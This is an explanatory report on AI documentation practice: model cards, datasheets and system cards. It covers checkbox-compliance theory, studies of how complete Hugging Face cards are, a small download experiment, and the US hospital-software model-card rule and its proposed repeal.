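# AI model documentation: is it complete, who reads it, and does it change decisions?

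## What AI documentation is and how to tell whether it works

AI documentation consists of written records that describe the data behind an AI system, how its developers built and tested it, what they think it is good for, and what could go wrong with it. Developers write most of these records, and organisations that buy or deploy AI systems write some of the rest. The practice took shape around 2018, when researchers proposed standard formats for describing datasets and models. Companies adopted these formats voluntarily at first, but California and the European Union have since made some kinds of documentation compulsory.

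It is much less clear whether the documents help than whether they exist. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy nonprofit. They found plenty of theory about how documents should help, but only limited evidence linking them directly to better outcomes. Only eight of the 37 proposals included empirical evidence about using the format.

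### The main documents

A model card is a short structured document that covers what an AI model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They had in mind commercial face-recognition and comment-moderation systems that worked worse for some groups than for others, which came out only after release, when people affected by the errors complained. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show such differences, so the core of a card is a breakdown of test results by group and by combinations of groups (older women, say, as well as women and older people separately).

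The full template has nine sections, with contents including the model's version and licence, intended uses, metrics, test data, ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted it to fit on one or two pages and listed seven kinds of reader: AI practitioners, other model developers, software developers building on the model, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the model, technically knowledgeable individuals, and people the model affects.

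They also filled in two sample cards. The card for a smile detector showed that the model was wrong far more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups that way. The card for a tool that scores comments for toxicity showed that the first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that teams which had to produce a card at every launch might catch such problems sooner. They acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought no standard could soon prevent misleading cards. They left the study of how readers use cards to future work.

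A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where components as simple as capacitors come with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The team that builds the dataset writes the datasheet by answering questions that range from why the data was collected to how it will be maintained. The datasheet is meant for people who might use the data and need to know what is in it, and for the creators themselves, because answering the questions should make them reflect. For that reason, Gebru and colleagues want creators to read every question before they collect any data, and they oppose automating the process. They add that a datasheet does not prove what the dataset contains.

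A system card is a longer report that an AI developer publishes with a release, covering safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for releasing. The "system" includes the filters and other software around the model. Companies often call the same kind of report a "model card", according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). OpenAI presents its *GPT-5.6* system card as an account of what it did before deployment to understand and reduce the models' safety risks. Developers can also add to a card later. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda to the cards for its later GPT-6 models.

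These reports have grown well beyond two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, treats that length as routine. Winecoff and Bogen already doubted that anyone without technical training could use reports of 50-odd pages.

An impact assessment examines the likely effects of a system or project and is supposed to be written before the decision to go ahead. The organisation that wants to deploy the system usually writes it, for whoever must approve the deployment and for the people the system will affect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces algorithmic impact assessments to a 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, who modelled them on environmental assessment.

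### Checkbox compliance

Critics say organisations write many of these documents only to show they have met a duty. Checkbox compliance here means producing a required document in the expected form without doing, or acting on, the work it should record. Two bodies of work from outside AI explain how this could become normal.

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but left unclear what they had to do about it. Employers adopted visible measures such as anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Many of these changed little, because the offices had no real authority and managers carried on as before. The measures still spread from firm to firm, until having them came to be seen as compliance, and courts eventually adopted the same view. Edelman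 uses the term "symbolic compliance" for employers' creation of structures that signal attention to the law, whether or not they work. She calls the whole process, in which courts take their idea of compliance from the organisations they are judging, "legal endogeneity".

There is decent evidence for the last step. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that each structure a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with roughly two-thirds lower odds of the employee winning anything. For a structure that a judge had examined and found adequate, the odds were about 70 per cent lower, so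 an unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much as a good one. In one case, the policy required the employee to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

Written opinions cannot show whether the policy swayed the judge or the judge decided first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues lean towards the view that the policy swayed the judge, partly because the pattern also holds in a type of ruling where judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. They point out that employers learn the same lesson either way.

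If AI documents work like this, one would expect them to spread quickly in much the same form, and regulators or courts to treat the existence of a card as a sign of care without checking its numbers. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay on Edelman's book, identifies three conditions that contribute to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries. A rule that requires "appropriate" AI risk management could easily meet all three. But symbolic compliance isn't inevitable. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that employer agreements with hiring goals and timetables raised the number of women and minority managers when someone held the employer to them.

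In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power began with the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, when audits spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He argued that much of this checking was ritual. Auditors can't watch every lesson or operation, so they inspect the organisation's own records of how it controls its work. The records may stop reflecting the work, which Power calls decoupling, or people may change how they work to make the records look good, which he calls colonisation.

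If Power is right, people who check AI documents would confirm that a risk process exists and that somebody signed the form, but they would rarely rerun a test, and the remedy after a failure would be more documents. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) extends his warning to scientific reviewing, arguing that authors can game a checklist that asks for a paragraph of justification and that a small test that runs and leaves logs is better evidence. Maltby (2007) rejected Power's thesis in *There is no such thing as audit society*, and Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, is still answering questions about the mechanism that would keep such rituals going. The thesis suggests what to look for in AI documentation, but that work has yet to be done.

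### Four questions and a loan model

Both accounts come down to gaps between a document and the things that should surround it. Four questions find the gaps:

1. Is the document filled in?
2. Do tests or records support its contents?
3. Who reads it?
4. What decision would have gone differently without it?

The usual measure of whether documentation has been filled in is its completeness rate, the share of requested items or sections that contain anything, accurate or not. This rate depends on what the template includes. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, argues that documentation emphasizes some risks and understates others, so a fully completed form can still miss risks that the template leaves out. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, found that developers write mainly about capability and reliability and neglect explainability,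 user autonomy and fairness, even though model cards were invented because of unfair performance across groups.

The four answers depend little on one another, as an invented example shows. A vendor sells banks a model that scores loan applicants and supplies a nine-section model card with it. The most important number is the share of good payers whom the model wrongly rejects, which is 6 per cent overall but 14 per cent for applicants under 25.

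Suppose all nine sections of a model card are full. The card gives 6 per cent for every age group because an employee copied the table from last year's model. It reaches the bank two months after the contract, and a procurement officer files it unopened. The card's completeness rate is 100 per cent, but it fails on accuracy, readership and effect on decisions.

Now suppose the card contains only the overall figure, with the test data and code attached so that anyone could reproduce it. The figure is sound, but eight sections are blank, nobody opens the file, and the bank makes the same loans it would have made without the card.

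Suppose instead that a newspaper links to the card and 40,000 people read it. The card contains only a few lines and a promise, not backed by any test, that the model treats all ages equally. Some readers are angry, but the vendor and the bank change nothing.

In the last case, an analyst at the vendor sees that the template has a row for age, runs a rough check, and notices the problem with young applicants. The team retrains the model before selling it. With the deadline due, the vendor publishes a card with most sections blank and last year's table still in it, and no customer ever reads it. The card is very poor as a document, but it is the only one of the four whose preparation led to anyone getting a loan.

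### Readers, writers and timing

An effect on the writer occurs when having to write or publish the document makes its author test, fix or drop something, as happened with the retrained model. An effect through readers occurs when someone outside the writing team reads the document and acts on it, as when a bank sees the 14 per cent figure and buys from a competitor. Winecoff and Bogen make nearly the same distinction between the process of documenting and the finished document.

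A model card can change a reader's decisions only if it is accurate and the reader has the power to act on it. It can change the writer's decisions even if it is never finished, as long as the writer gets the questions early and has enough time and authority to respond to the answers. Writers probably also need to believe that someone might read the card. A vendor who has learnt that no bank opens the cards has less reason to run the age check next year.

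Documentation can influence a decision only if it arrives before the decision is made. Mitchell and colleagues expected a model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its benefits outweighed its risks. The card therefore comes after the developer's main decision, but in time for a bank that is still comparing vendors. A system card published on launch day cannot help an outsider stop that launch, although it can affect who adopts the model and perhaps how the company tests the next one. Staff who see a draft before launch are better placed to influence the release. A decision gate addresses both timing and authority, because a release, purchase or project cannot proceed until someone has reviewed the document and approved it.

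Writers lose more than readers when documentation is late. Once the data are in and the model is trained, answering the documentation's questions can no longer lead to much redesign. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners who reconstruct the facts afterwards find it slow and make mistakes, and that people in a hurry reuse text from documents about other systems. A late document can still have some use. For example, a rejected applicant might cite it in a complaint, which is one of the uses Mitchell and colleagues hoped for.

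### What would count as evidence

A program can easily count the blank sections in thousands of model cards. Checking whether a card's contents are supported takes much more work, because someone has to rerun the tests or compare the card with internal records. For a proprietary model, only the developer or an auditor with access can do this.

Access logs are a starting point for measuring readership, but they record only that someone opened a file, not whether that person understood it. They also count automated visits and miss people who read a forwarded PDF. The total may not matter much anyway, because one credit officer with a veto matters more than 40,000 newspaper readers.

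A randomised experiment gives the cleanest evidence of whether documentation changes decisions. Researchers could randomly give some bank staff a loan model with its card and others the model alone, then compare what they buy. To test the effect on the people who write the cards, they could randomly assign some development teams to fill in the card before training and others after launch, then compare the models. Where nobody can randomise, researchers can compare developers before and after a new legal duty takes effect, preferably alongside developers whom the duty doesn't cover, because AI changes fast enough to hide most effects of documentation. Comparing models that have good cards with models that don't gives weak evidence, because careful developers probably write better cards and build better models, even if the cards have no effect.

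Records of blocked or altered releases are the most direct evidence that documentation works, provided they include the reason. In a preview system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Because the officials acted after that briefing, the episode suggests that early disclosure to someone who can influence a release can change it, but offers little evidence that the published card did.

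Corrections are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists fixes dated two days after publication, including corrections to wrong model names on several figures. Somebody reread the card closely, but we would need to know whether that person worked at Anthropic before counting the corrections as an effect through readers.

An absence of blocked releases is also ambiguous. It might mean that nobody acts on the documents, or that developers fix the worst problems because they expect a review. Drafts and version histories could show which is true, but companies mostly keep them internal.

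## Model cards on Hugging Face: what is filled in, and an experiment on downloads

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where anyone can publish AI models and datasets for others to download. Each model's files are stored in a folder called a repository, and the Hub displays the folder's README file as the model card. Hugging Face supplies a template, but developers can skip sections or upload a model with no card at all. Because the cards are public and sit in the same place in every repository, a program can collect all of them. The Hub is therefore the best place to study whether developers fill in model cards, though it is much less useful for finding out whether the contents are true or whether anybody reads them.

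### What developers had filled in by October 2022

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) covered only 50 Hugging Face cards, but Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, collected every card on the Hub as of 1 October 2022. They found that 32,111 of 74,970 model repositories had a card, or 42.8 per cent. A figure caption in the paper gives the same percentage, but the text gives 44.2 per cent.

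Models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of all downloads, so the missing cards mostly belonged to models that few people used. This doesn't mean that cards attract downloads. Liang and colleagues' journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), adds that organisations follow the template more closely than individuals do, and a well-known organisation's model would probably be popular even without a card.

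The cards themselves were very uneven. These are the shares of cards with each section:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly use model cards to describe how they made the model. Fewer than one in five cards cover where the model fails, and fewer than one in six cover how well it works, although Mitchell and colleagues designed the format around test results. Not every model has a card, so the shares are lower across the whole Hub, where only about 7 per cent of models had a limitations section.

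Cards for popular models were longer as well as more complete. Those for the top 100 models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Even so, only 20 per cent of the top 100 had every section that Hugging Face recommends.

After adjusting for the type of model, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by nearly 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising by about 0.2 points. The number of models on the Hub was doubling every 22 weeks at the time, so the decline may be due more to new developers joining than to established developers becoming careless.

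### How a program recognises a section

Developers name their sections however they like, so Liang and colleagues searched both the headings and the text for keywords. "Training Procedure" and "Training Results" both count as training, for example, and a mention of CO2 counts as environmental impact. The search assigned a category to 89.51 per cent of sections. This figure doesn't measure how often the category was correct, though Liang and colleagues take it as validation of the method. Measuring that would require someone to read a sample of sections and compare them with their assigned categories.

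The program also removed tables, code, links and images before analysing the text. This matters most for evaluation sections, because developers often put test results in tables. Removing the tables may partly explain why Liang and colleagues found results in only 26.9 per cent of these sections.

Like any completeness rate, the results also don't measure accuracy. In the loan example, the table copied from last year's card would count as complete.

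In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) report that 21,902 of the Hub's 55,280 models, or 39.62 per cent, had non-empty cards on 4 July 2022. This is consistent with the count three months later. Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 378 cards and checked whether the text under each heading matched that heading.

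Headings often had no text under them. About 52 per cent of the cards had a heading for intended use, but well over half of those headings (31 per cent of all cards) were empty. Training data headings were empty nearly as often. "Model details", the most common section, had content that didn't belong there in 21.6 per cent of cards. A program that relies on headings could count all of these sections as filled in.

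Oreamuno and colleagues found ethical considerations in one of 378 cards (0.3 per cent), and the same was true of caveats and recommendations. One of the cards without either belonged to a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice-president. These rates are hard to compare with Liang and colleagues' much higher 17.4 per cent for limitations because the studies used different categories. Oreamuno and colleagues sorted text into the headings of the original template, while Liang and colleagues' keyword search could pick up a warning under any heading. The difference is a good reason to state what researchers were looking for when quoting a completeness rate.

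### Sections with little in them

Environmental impact was the rarest section, appearing in 639 cards. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of these, or 84.8 per cent, matched the template text of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model for the user and generate part of its card. That leaves 97 cards, about 0.3 per cent of all those studied, in which a person might have written the section.

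The automatic text has some value because it includes an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, which is more than nearly all other cards provide. Liang and colleagues welcome the tools for that reason. But developers can publish the section without looking at it, so requiring one would probably have little effect on them.

Some limitations sections contain disclaimers that don't help users predict what will go wrong. A typical disclaimer states that the model is for demonstration only, or that anyone who deploys it is responsible for the risks. Liang and colleagues used software to group the sentences in limitations sections by topic, and found disclaimers in 11.6 per cent of the sections overall but in 89.2 per cent of those in the top 100 cards.

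The popular models' limitations sections also had more substance. About half discussed weaknesses in the data and about half discussed weaknesses in the model, compared with 30.1 and 27.2 per cent of all limitations sections. Some of these points are useful, such as a warning that a summarising model ignores everything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Others would apply to almost any model, such as a warning that text from the internet may contain all sorts of biases.

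At least 31 per cent of the sections contained no disclaimer, data limitation or model limitation that the software could identify, and the share is higher if some sections covered more than one of these topics. Some of the sections with none identified probably described real problems in unusual words, since this kind of grouping leaves out sentences that don't resemble others. Those sections would be worth reading by hand.

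### An experiment with 42 new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how much people use a model. They selected 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, all dated from 2021 or 2022 and with either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper then wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each.

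The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 in the week of 14 November. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They also randomly chose 92 control models that met the same conditions and did not change their pages.

They analysed the results with a method called difference-in-differences, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the models with new cards averaged 1,000 downloads a week before the change and 1,200 after it, a rise of 20 per cent. Suppose the control models went from 500 to 550 over the same weeks, a rise of 10 per cent. The controls had no new cards, so something else, perhaps growing interest in AI, must have lifted their downloads. If it lifted both groups equally, the cards can take credit only for the rest:

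(1.20 − 1.00) − (1.10 − 1.00) = 0.10

The estimated effect is therefore 10 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate if nobody had written cards. As in this example, Liang and colleagues measured each model against its own earlier average so that a few extremely popular models wouldn't dominate the result.

For the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the controls showed no significant change. For the batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent (−1.5 to 5.9), about the same as the 2.4 per cent rise in the controls.

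Liang and colleagues suggest that the US Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the larger batch, because fewer people were downloading models. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November in 2022, within three weeks of both uploads. A holiday should also reduce downloads of the control models, which are included to correct for such shared dips.

They also mention the small sample, which is a better explanation for the disagreement, but it casts doubt mainly on the 29 per cent figure. In a group of 16, a single model whose downloads quintupled would add 25 percentage points to the average, though the journal version mentions a robust regression, which may give such outliers less weight. The larger batch was big enough to show a 29 per cent rise if new cards typically caused one, since the top of its interval is 5.9 per cent.

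The preprint calls the overall result a moderate increase, which seems generous. A simple average over all 42 models is about 12 per cent, but it isn't representative of either batch, and the evidence is about as consistent with no effect as with a moderate one. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies. In the journal version, they moved the experiment to the extended data and no longer mention it in the abstract.

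### What downloads reveal about reading

If a larger experiment found a solid increase in downloads, it would show that something about the new page led to the increase, but it would be weak evidence that people had read the card.

One problem is that many downloads don't involve a person looking at the page. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best* that the Hub's download counts include automated retrievals. A company's program might fetch the same model every time it starts up. A person who does visit might notice that the page is long and looks well maintained, copy a few lines of code and leave without reading the limitations.

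A useful card can also reduce downloads. If the bank in the loan example saw the 14 per cent figure and decided not to download the model, the card would count as a failure in a download study. An experiment on reading cards would need to measure a different outcome, such as whether people who see an accurate warning are less likely to pick a model unsuitable for their task.

Documentation correlates with popularity. Wu and colleagues examined 66,909 models from February 2026, leaving out recent uploads, small files and models with fewer than two likes. The cards of the most downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80 per cent. But the groups overlap so much that a random card from the top group is longer than one from the bottom group only about 65 per cent of the time. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) likewise found better documentation among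 the top 1,000 than among the bottom 1,000 of the Hub's 15,000 most popular models.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested models as well as examining their cards. It covered the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Models with fuller cards tended to rank higher in downloads, with a correlation of about 0.62, but the correlation between fuller cards and actual performance was only about 0.15 to 0.23 in most tests. A good card is therefore a weak sign of a good model. Kadasi and colleagues note that the link with popularity could run both ways, since a developer whose model becomes popular has more reason to improve its card. None of these correlations can show which way it runs. The 2022 experiment could have, but it produced two different answers.

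### Dataset cards

The Hub also has cards for datasets, with sections on how people made the data and what to consider before using it. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) counted 24,065 datasets on the Hub on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 (58.2 per cent) had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty, so 30.9 per cent of the datasets had a card with any content.

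The 7,433 datasets with non-empty cards received 95.0 per cent of downloads. As with models, this mostly reflects a few very popular items, because 82 datasets accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads.

Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0 per cent had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. The figure for popular models was only 20 per cent. A likely reason popular datasets do better is that Hugging Face, according to Oreamuno and colleagues, enforces the template for dataset cards, so the headings are already in place.

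But in the top 100 cards, descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70 per cent of the text, while the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, bias and other limitations, took up just 2.1 per cent. Nearly all of these cards would pass a completeness check, and a user worried about bias would learn very little from most of them.

Oreamuno and colleagues checked 321 dataset cards by hand. Only 12 per cent identified the people who labelled the data, 18 per cent identified who had produced the original material, and 41 per cent covered licensing. Anyone planning to build a product with one of the other datasets would have to find out elsewhere whether they were allowed to.

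### What has changed since 2022

The Hub has grown much larger, and a higher share of its models now have cards. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models, about 25 times as many as Liang and colleagues, and found cards for 67.04 per cent of them. The median card had 238 words. The mean was 436, raised by a few very long files, including one of about 2.8 million words.

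It's harder to say whether the cards have become more informative. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The study used a tool that gathers information from a model's page and files into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. The tool found training or reference datasets for 39.35 per cent of models, technical limitations for 16.74 per cent and a safety risk assessment for 9.76 per cent. It found energy consumption for 19 models.

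The limitations figure is almost the same as the 17.4 per cent from 2022, but the two aren't directly comparable. Erfan and colleagues left out unpopular models, which should raise the rate, and included models without cards, which should lower it. Their tool also looks for different things. At most, we can say there is no sign of a large improvement.

Some fields look more complete. Erfan and colleagues found a licence for 73.14 per cent of models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, of which only 32 per cent had a specified licence and 14 per cent had disclosed training data. The studies selected models differently, which could also explain much of the gap in licensing.

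A few of Erfan and colleagues' results probably reflect the tool's limits more than what developers wrote. The tool found intended uses for none of the 97,940 models, but Oreamuno and colleagues found text on intended use in a fair number of the cards they read. The most likely explanation is that the tool doesn't extract this field properly. The same goes for ethical considerations and several other fields at exactly zero.

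Every model got full marks for the "required" fields, worth 20 points out of 100, because the tool itself fills them in with things like the file format and a serial number. Descriptions were present for 99.99 per cent of models, but Erfan and colleagues judged only 211 of them, or 0.22 per cent, to contain more than placeholder text. The lowest overall score was 46.6. A buyer who saw a score near 50 might think the developer had supplied half of the important information, when a good part of the score came from fields the tool had filled in.

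Hand-checking shows larger gaps in the cards. Kadasi and colleagues had four people check each card for 500 sentiment models against a list of 39 items. They found nothing on bias, risks and limitations in 96 per cent of the cards, and nothing on the training data in 68 per cent. For 23 per cent of the models, users couldn't tell which output meant positive and which meant negative, because the model returns something like "Label1". Among the 100 more varied cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 80 per cent had nothing on interpretability.

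Kadasi and colleagues also tried to check whether the performance scores in the cards were right, which few studies of the Hub attempt. About 60 per cent of the models had no score to check. Of the rest, about 88 per cent performed worse in the team's tests than their cards indicated, and the researchers conclude that most developers overstate performance.

The result doesn't show that the reported scores were false. The cards almost never identified the test data, so Kadasi and colleagues had to use other datasets, mainly tweets, product reviews and financial news. A model can score 90 per cent on hotel reviews and 70 per cent on tweets, and both scores can be accurate. The result does show that users shouldn't expect a score to carry over to their own data. For most of these models, nobody outside the development team can check whether the reported scores are true, because they don't know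 which data to repeat the test on.

### Cards that software writes

Much of the growth in coverage may come from tools that write cards automatically. Many models on the Hub are derivatives, which are existing models that someone has adapted, for example by training them further on a particular kind of text. Laufer and colleagues found that almost all models with a known parent or offspring have a card, but a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

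Further training can change how a model behaves, including where it fails, so the parent's test results may no longer apply to the derivative, which is the model the user will run. A short card for the derivative is enough only if the derivative behaves like its parent and the card links to a good one for the parent.

Language models can now produce much fuller cards than these templates. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 models from their papers and technical files, then compared the results with the cards people had written. They found that 54 per cent of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The errors came mainly from speculation and citations that didn't support the text. Sections that called for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations,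 resembled the human versions less than factual sections did.

If developers widely adopt tools that generate model cards, the completeness rate will no longer be a useful measure of effort, because a developer could publish a card with plausible text in every section without having considered any of the questions. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets for this reason. But users would often be better off with a generated card than an empty page, provided it was clear which parts nobody had checked.

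The test by Toma and colleagues was also easy, because they chose popular models with long, detailed cards. They found that the quality of the generated cards depended heavily on whether the language model had a research paper to work from. Erfan and colleagues found a link to a paper for only 13.5 per cent of the models they studied. For the rest, a language model would have to work mostly from configuration files, which rarely record where a model fails. Newer AI agents could try to fill that gap by running tests themselves, which would add information that the developer may never have known.

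## Model cards in US hospital software: required in 2025, repealed in 2026

Model cards are optional on Hugging Face, but the US federal government required something very similar for hospital software from January 2025. In October 2026 it decided to drop the requirement, partly because it had no public evidence that anyone read the cards.

The cards describe predictive tools inside electronic health records, the software hospital staff use to look up test results, write notes and order drugs. A typical tool estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Other tools predict which patients will miss an appointment or return to hospital soon after discharge. Many of these tools are made by the company that sells the hospital its record software.

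### What one vendor's documents covered before the rule

The best evidence on vendor documentation before the requirement is *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied 12 predictive models from Epic, one of the largest US vendors of medical record software. They chose the models that Epic's customers used most in March 2021, including those for sepsis, readmission and missed appointments. Epic supplies a "model brief" with each model, which the researchers compare to the leaflet that comes with a drug.

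To decide what a brief should contain, they collected 15 guidelines on reporting predictive models, including the original model card proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, and merged overlapping items, which left 220. Four reviewers with experience of deploying such models read every brief, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Pairs of reviewers agreed 76 per cent of the time, so the counts involve a fair amount of judgement.

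The median brief contained 39 per cent of the items that applied to it, and the range was 31 to 47 per cent. Of the 176 items that applied to at least one model, 57 appeared in none of the briefs.

These rates look worse than they are, because no hospital needs all 220 items. Only one guideline asked for 77 of them, and 28 were different measures of performance, many of them nearly redundant. Without the performance measures, the median rises to 43 per cent. When Lu and colleagues scored the briefs against one guideline at a time, the median was 53 per cent. It's more useful to look at which items Epic left out:

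| Item | Share of briefs that reported it |
|---|---|
| How staff should use the model in care | 100% |
| Description of the data | 100% |
| AUROC (how well the model ranks patients by risk) | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts that are right) | 67% |
| How the developers handled missing data | 50% |
| Sensitivity (share of real cases that the model catches) | 42% |
| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty | 0% |

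An invented example shows why a hospital would want the missing numbers. Suppose a sepsis alert covers 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. It flags 40 of them, a sensitivity of 80 per cent, but it also flags 190 of the other 950 patients. Only 40 of the 230 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of about 17 per cent, so staff answer nearly six alerts for every case the alert catches. A hospital can't work this out from the AUROC, because the number of false alarms depends on where the hospital sets the threshold and how common sepsis is among its patients.

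Some items appeared in at most one of the 12 briefs, such as how to monitor the model's predictions after launch, when to stop using it, and how well it worked for combinations of groups. Epic did better than most developers on Hugging Face, since every brief included at least one test result. But Epic's briefs had similar gaps. They gave a good account of how Epic built the models but much less information about how the models might fail.

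The study covers a single vendor, and the reviewers checked whether information was present, without testing whether it was true.

### What the 2024 rule required

The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies record software. ONC (2024) published the rule, known as HTI-1, on 9 January 2024. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Nearly all non-federal general hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, according to a government report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026).

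HTI-1 replaced an older certification standard for decision support, meaning any software that advises staff about a patient's care. Since 2012, certified software had been required to show the source of such advice, for example by citing a publication. HTI-1 required far more information about predictive tools, and vendors had until the end of 2024 to update their products.

For each predictive tool it supplied, a vendor had to make 31 facts available to users, which the rule calls source attributes. They cover the following matters, as summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a blog about AI in medicine:

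- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

The list is about a seventh as long as the one Lu and colleagues compiled, and it includes several of the subjects neglected in Epic's briefs.

Users could see the attributes in the record software. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), which sets out the certification standard, the software also had to let "a limited set of identified users" choose which tools to activate. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert would not normally be one of them. The users who could activate tools had the model card in the same system where they made that choice.

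Vendors had to provide the attributes for any predictive tool included in the certified product, even if another company had developed it, according to ONC's vendor guide, *Decision support interventions*. For tools that a hospital built or bought separately, the vendor only had to provide somewhere to enter the information. ONC (2024) told vendors that they were not responsible for what users entered there. A hospital could therefore have a full card for its vendor's sepsis alert and an empty one for an alert it bought from a start-up, without anyone breaking the rule.

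HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), a trade-press report, describes this duty as including monitoring for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change. Vendors had to keep reviewing their risk practices and the attributes. At least in principle, these duties made it harder to comply by only filling in the card, because a vendor had to do some of the work that the card described.

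The agency predicted that hospitals with better information from model cards would choose more accurate tools, and that this would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. For that to happen, vendors had to report performance honestly, someone at the hospital had to read the figures before choosing, a better tool had to exist, and the hospital had to be willing to switch.

### The proposal to repeal it

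On 29 December 2025, ONC (2025) proposed removing the source attributes and the risk-management duty. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised another seven, including the one for decision support.

Politics had already weakened the rule. In justifying HTI-1, the agency had cited two executive orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump revoked both on his first day in office in January 2025, and a further order told agencies to review anything they had done under the AI order. The agency pointed out that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden's AI order, but it still treated the new policy as a reason to drop them. It then gave four other reasons:

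1. Vendors reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. The agency had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data.
2. It had found no research showing that the attributes helped hospitals evaluate and use AI, and it concluded that the benefits predicted in HTI-1 were not appearing.
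3. The rule burdened vendors of certified software, while other companies with similar health AI products faced no such requirement. The agency said it lacked the legal authority to treat them all alike.
4. Vendors said that the requirements were a burden and held back innovation.

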